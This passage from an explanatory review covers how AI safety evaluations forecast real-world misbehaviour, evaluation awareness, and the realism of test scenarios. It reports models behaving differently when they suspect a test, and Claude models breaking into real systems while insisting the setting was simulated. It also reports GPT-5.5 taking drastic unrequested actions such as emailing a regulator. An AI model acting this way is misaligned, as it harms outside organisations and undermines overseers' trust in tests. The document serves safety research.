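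In real use, the rate for a typical category also varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, possibly because OpenAI changed the model's instructions during that time. If the rate of persona lapses varies in the same way, a test could rank two models correctly and still fail to match what users saw in a particular week.

### The categories closest to persona

Three of the 20 categories relate closely to the default persona: claiming real-world experiences, encouraging emotional reliance, and reinforcing a user's delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs, which Williams and colleagues list under mental health. None of the categories concerns keeping an assigned role. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

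| Category | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims real-world experiences | 49.0 | 15.4 | 34.5 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Mental health | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The forecast was too low in all three, and GPT-5.2's old rate was closer every time. With only three categories from one release, this could be chance. Another possible reason is that the simulation generates only the next reply. Emotional reliance may build over many exchanges, as a warm reply draws a more personal message, which then draws a warmer reply. A single new reply at the end of GPT-5.2's conversation would miss most of that. But Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement.

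The categories would need adjusting before anyone used them for characters. An assistant that claims to have spent the weekend in Lisbon has abandoned its usual persona, but a model playing an innkeeper stays in character when it says it was up at dawn baking bread. The published definition covers claims of first-hand experiences, possessions and contacts but doesn't mention roles the user asked for.

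### A version that outsiders can run

Because only OpenAI can replay its private conversations, the researchers repeated the study with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT logs from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in a given category 63.9 per cent of the time.

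A model's private reasoning helps a grader recognise deception, but outside researchers usually can't read it. When the grader couldn't see this reasoning, the average forecast error for the categories that depend on it rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that forecasts from WildChat had errors about 37 times larger for six categories connected with long tasks and tools, such as lying about what a tool returned. WildChat's conversations are also short. About two-thirds of the sample had no more than two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. Conversations this short can show whether a model claims to have a body, but not whether a model playing Gaston would start acting like an assistant after 50 rounds.

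Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of the conversations to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, a tool in which one model invents a scenario and plays the user and the surrounding software for another. The rankings from the replayed conversations and from Petri's invented scenarios agreed on 53 of 55 pairs of models.

This is the best evidence so far that scores from invented scenes can carry over to ordinary conversation, but it has two weaknesses. Both sets of scores followed a similar trend over time, and any two measures that improve with newer models will produce similar rankings. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both sets of scores may reflect common faults such as complying too readily. The comparison also doesn't include real use, because OpenAI can't see how other companies' models behave with those companies' users.

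### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a carefully designed scene can produce misleading results. Williams and colleagues measured this evaluation awareness in three ways, all with GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each finished conversation was real or a test. They also searched the original model's reasoning for remarks that someone was testing its alignment, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how somebody might grade or monitor it.

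| Material | Labelled a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| AIME, a mathematics contest | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The simulation looked almost exactly like real use, but the model recognised nearly every ordinary test. It relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. When it mistook real conversations for tests, the users were often doing homework or trying the model out.

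In the last row, GPT-5.2 recognised almost every contest problem when asked, but never mentioned an alignment test while solving one. A model's silence is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't noticed a test. However, a model that can identify a test when asked may not have been thinking about it at the time.

Models have become better at telling tests from real conversations. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 413 test transcripts and 333 real ones. For a randomly chosen pair of one test and one real conversation, the weakest models would give the test the higher suspicion score about 76 per cent of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89 per cent. The newest model from each of the three closed-source companies did best in its family.

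Li and colleagues also found a problem that affects replayed conversations. All the models they tested rated conversations written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. The difference remained even after they replaced as many as nine of the last messages. An earlier model's style therefore survives in the rest of the conversation, and a new model may detect it.

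OpenAI has since made deployment simulation a regular part of its safety reports, including the one for GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 coding tasks from the company's own staff, with another model imitating the tools. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6 per cent of the replayed tasks, compared with 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 per cent in the original sessions. The imitation tools may be why GPT-6 Astra's rate was higher in the replays than in the original sessions.

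On these tasks, Astra also received fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol (34 against 73). To check whether suspicion explained the difference, OpenAI left out every task where either model had shown awareness. Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags. Suspicion expressed in the reasoning is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the check can't detect suspicion that the models didn't express there.

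Awareness was far more common in invented scenarios. According to the system card, the safety lab Apollo Research found it in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6 per cent at the highest. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in those scenarios were not substantial evidence for or against its alignment.

### Does noticing change behaviour?

Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports an earlier case of this concern, in which Apollo couldn't rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rate in tests was partly due to the model recognising that it was being tested. Anthropic called this awareness an "urgent sign" that the company's test scenarios needed to be more realistic.

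Later evidence is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that control robots. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash voiced suspicion of a test, 24 per cent of its episodes were unsafe, compared with 39 per cent when it didn't. But some tasks may look more like tests and also be easier to handle safely, which could explain some of the gap. Suspicion also doesn't always lead to safe behaviour. In one episode, the model reasoned that the "correct" behaviour might be to refuse, guessed that the test "probably wants the pour done", and poured the liquid.

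Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* shows how such comparisons can mislead. Overall, GPT-5 deceived less in samples where it said it was being tested. But the link was inconsistent within individual scenarios, so the overall pattern came from differences between scenarios. Apollo no longer regards this pattern as clear evidence that GPT-5 behaved better because it had noticed the test.

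Experiments that directly change a model's awareness of being tested avoid this problem. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews several. In some, adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often a model acted covertly. In another, which used open-weight reasoning models, there was at most a small effect on answers. A tester therefore can't correct every model's score by the same amount.

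Making a scene more realistic can also change which faults appear. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) showed four models pairs of transcripts, each with one from a Petri audit and one from a real chat. The models judged the audit more realistic 1 to 14 per cent of the time. The researchers then had the auditor write several versions of each message and revise them using criticism from a copy of the model under test. This raised the figures to between 6 and 26 per cent, still well below the 50 per cent expected if the models couldn't tell the transcripts apart.

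In the original audits, Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually refused when the scenario was openly harmful. In the more realistic audits, it more often went along with harm that came up during routine work or after friendly conversation. GPT-5.5 changed in the other direction. In the original audits, it took drastic steps that nobody had asked for, such as emailing a regulator, when it found documented wrongdoing, was bluntly told to drop the matter and had no one to consult. The realistic audits never combined all three conditions, and GPT-5.5 raised its concerns through normal channels.

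Dramatists put characters in that kind of situation. A good scene has a clear conflict, high stakes and no easy way out, so a test based on one may bring out behaviour that users rarely see and miss how a model behaves in ordinary use.

### What a fictional scene adds

A scene set in a stranded waiting room or a Song-dynasty village is also openly fictional, and a model may respond to that in at least three ways. It may treat the scene as a test and behave unusually well. It may treat it as a game and behave worse because, as Li and colleagues point out, actions in a simulation have no real consequences. Or it may take the fiction as permission to play a part, in which case a villain's threat is good acting and weak evidence of how the model would treat a user.

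A model's statements about its situation don't reliably show which of these is happening. Anthropic describes four incidents in which it gave Claude models a fictional hacking exercise and told them they had no internet access. A set-up mistake had left them connected, and they broke into real organisations' systems. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. When the researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged a greater risk of real harm but carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

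Anthropic at first accepted that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards that conclusion, which let them continue the task. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. So if a model playing a character does something cruel and says it is only a story, that may be true, or may be an excuse for something it would have done anyway.

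Giving a model a role to play also has a limited effect on its caution. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found that models were more likely to give harmful answers when assigned a role, but the characters that Zhang and colleagues studied were often too cautious to pursue their own goals.

Playing a character can also affect a model differently from telling a story about one. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) examines the internal signals that normally distinguish true statements from false ones. These signals changed a lot after conversations in which the model had apparently taken on a role, but much less after it had written a science-fiction story at the user's request. The study included only two such stories, but the result suggests that testers shouldn't treat all fiction as one condition.

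A tester could measure the effect of the fiction by giving a model the same decision in several forms. A father might ask how many tablets to give his sick daughter in an ordinary chat, in a scene where the model plays a pharmacist, and in a story the model is writing about a pharmacist. If the dose is dangerous only in the story, the model may be writing a careless character. If it is also dangerous in the scene, the tester needs to know whether real users will talk to the model in that role, because some of them will be asking about a real child.
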